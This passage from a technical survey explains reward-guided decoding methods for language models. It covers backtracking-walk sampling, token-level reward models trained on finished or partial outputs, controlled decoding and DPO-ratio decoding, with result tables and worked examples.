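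If the final weights are exact, the walk settles to the right relative frequencies of complete outputs, even when the value estimates for partial outputs are wrong. Those errors affect only how long it takes to settle. In the long run, the walk crosses each link between a partial output and its extension equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the extension's prior probability times its estimated value. A complete output has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its prior probability times its final weight.

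Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the final weights are exact, on the order of $H^2$ moves are enough for the walk's complete outputs of $H$ tokens to follow the reward-tilted distribution closely. The walk may stop at a partial output, so it can need about $H$ restarts, for a total of roughly $H^3$ moves. They point out a simple change that reduces the total to about $H^2$, compared with $H$ steps for ordinary generation. They also prove that when the estimates are accurate only on average, the walk gives most of the target's typical outputs a reasonable probability, but not necessarily the right one.

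The final weight is exact only relative to the reward in use. If the reward model overrates a finished answer, VGB samples correctly from a distribution that gives that answer too much probability.

The tests of VGB so far are small. In one, a language model completed strings of 32 brackets, and no tested setting of two standard methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than token-level sampling (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2) and did about equally well on the types of test case. To save time, the implementation stopped at the first complete output, so the theoretical guarantee no longer applies. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether particle filtering, which doesn't backtrack, can offer a comparable guarantee with limited computation.

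### Scoring every token

Some methods score each candidate for the next token, which lets the reward influence every choice but requires scores for outputs that are only a few tokens long. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those scores come from a reward model trained on finished outputs. The training loss depends only on the scores of finished outputs, so it does not constrain the scores of partial ones. In an extreme case, a model could score every partial output 0 and still rank all finished outputs perfectly, and guided generation would then follow the prior until the last token.

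This proves only that the scores can be useless. A real network applies what it learned from finished outputs to unfinished ones, although it may give a good beginning a low score just because the text stops mid-sentence.

Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on partial outputs. They cut both outputs in a comparison to the same length and label the beginning of the preferred output as preferred. With enough data, the difference between two scores reflects the probability that an output with the first beginning is preferred to one with the second. They show that each next-token probability is then proportional to a ratio of two reward-tilted distributions, one over text that includes the next token and one over text that stops just before it, so the sampler still doesn't draw from the usual reward-tilted distribution.

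Controlled decoding, a method by Mudgal and colleagues, uses the prior model to complete partial outputs, scores the results with an ordinary reward model, and trains another network to predict the final reward from the partial outputs. These predictions have a clear meaning, but they depend on how the prior model completes outputs, so using a different prior model requires retraining the network.

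The average reward is also not quite the right quantity for sampling from the tilted distribution. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, but at $\beta=1$ their average exponentiated rewards are $e\approx2.7$ and $(1+e^2)/2\approx4.2$, so the tilted distribution gives the riskier token more weight.

Rashid and colleagues compared these methods on 100 prompts per task. The table gives average scores from a separate reward model that reads finished outputs. The scales differ between columns.

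| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no reward | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Reward trained on finished outputs | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward trained on partial outputs | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

The reward model trained on finished outputs raised the summary score considerably, so its scores for partial outputs were informative. Training on partial outputs raised the summary score further, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries 73% of the time. On dialogue, the gain of 0.09 was smaller than the standard error of either average.

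Best-of-10 was much better than guidance on dialogue and general instructions, but it generates ten answers, while guidance generates one and calls the reward model ten times per token. With a 7-billion-parameter language model and a reward model about a twentieth of its size, Rashid and colleagues estimate that guidance adds 47% to the computation, compared with 900% for best-of-10. With a small language model and a reward model of similar size, guidance added 330% or 430%, depending on whether their figure of 4.3 times the base model is the total or the added computation. So token-level guidance is attractive mainly when the reward model is much smaller than the language model.

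### Following an implicit reward

A DPO-trained model can guide its own generation without a separate reward model, because the ratio of its probabilities to the prior's gives an implicit reward. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) applies this ratio to single tokens. At each step, it chooses the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. The aim is to remove the bias that the tuned model inherits from the prior.

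The ratio is unreliable for rare tokens, so the method considers only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least $\alpha$ times the highest probability. The example below uses $\alpha=0.1$.

| Token | Prior | After DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 |

Greedy decoding from the tuned model chooses A. The ratio alone would choose C, which may be nonsense. The filter removes every token below 0.05, so the method chooses B.

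Berdoz and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models on six preference datasets. Their method had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, as measured by an automatic score they call the oracle reward. It beat greedy decoding from the DPO model on 60% to 99% of prompts, and best-of-2 on 59% to 95%. Best-of-2 is a fair comparison in terms of compute, since the new method runs two models at every step, but best-of-N with a larger N would be a harder test. An automatic score can also miss over-optimisation, so human judgments would be stronger evidence.

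The method searches greedily for a high reward and is closely related to the beam search that failed on the 40-bit strings, so these results may seem to conflict with the case against search. If DPO training were perfect, the ratio for a token would equal $V(y_{1:t})/V(y_{<t})$, by the formula for exact sampling. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the method would choose the token with the highest value, as beam search of width 1 does. On the 40-bit strings, it would start with 1 and miss the best outputs.

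Its success on preference data suggests that such traps are uncommon there, or that missing a few excellent answers does less harm than keeping the prior's bias. It may also have succeeded because DPO had changed the models only slightly. On the UltraFeedback dataset, DPO raised the greedy score of one Llama model only from 0.58 to 0.68, while following the ratio raised it to 2.21. A model that training has barely changed can be pushed much further in the same direction, but the same push is more likely to amplify errors if DPO has already changed the model a lot. The filter can't stop an answer that is made of plausible tokens but is wrong as a whole.
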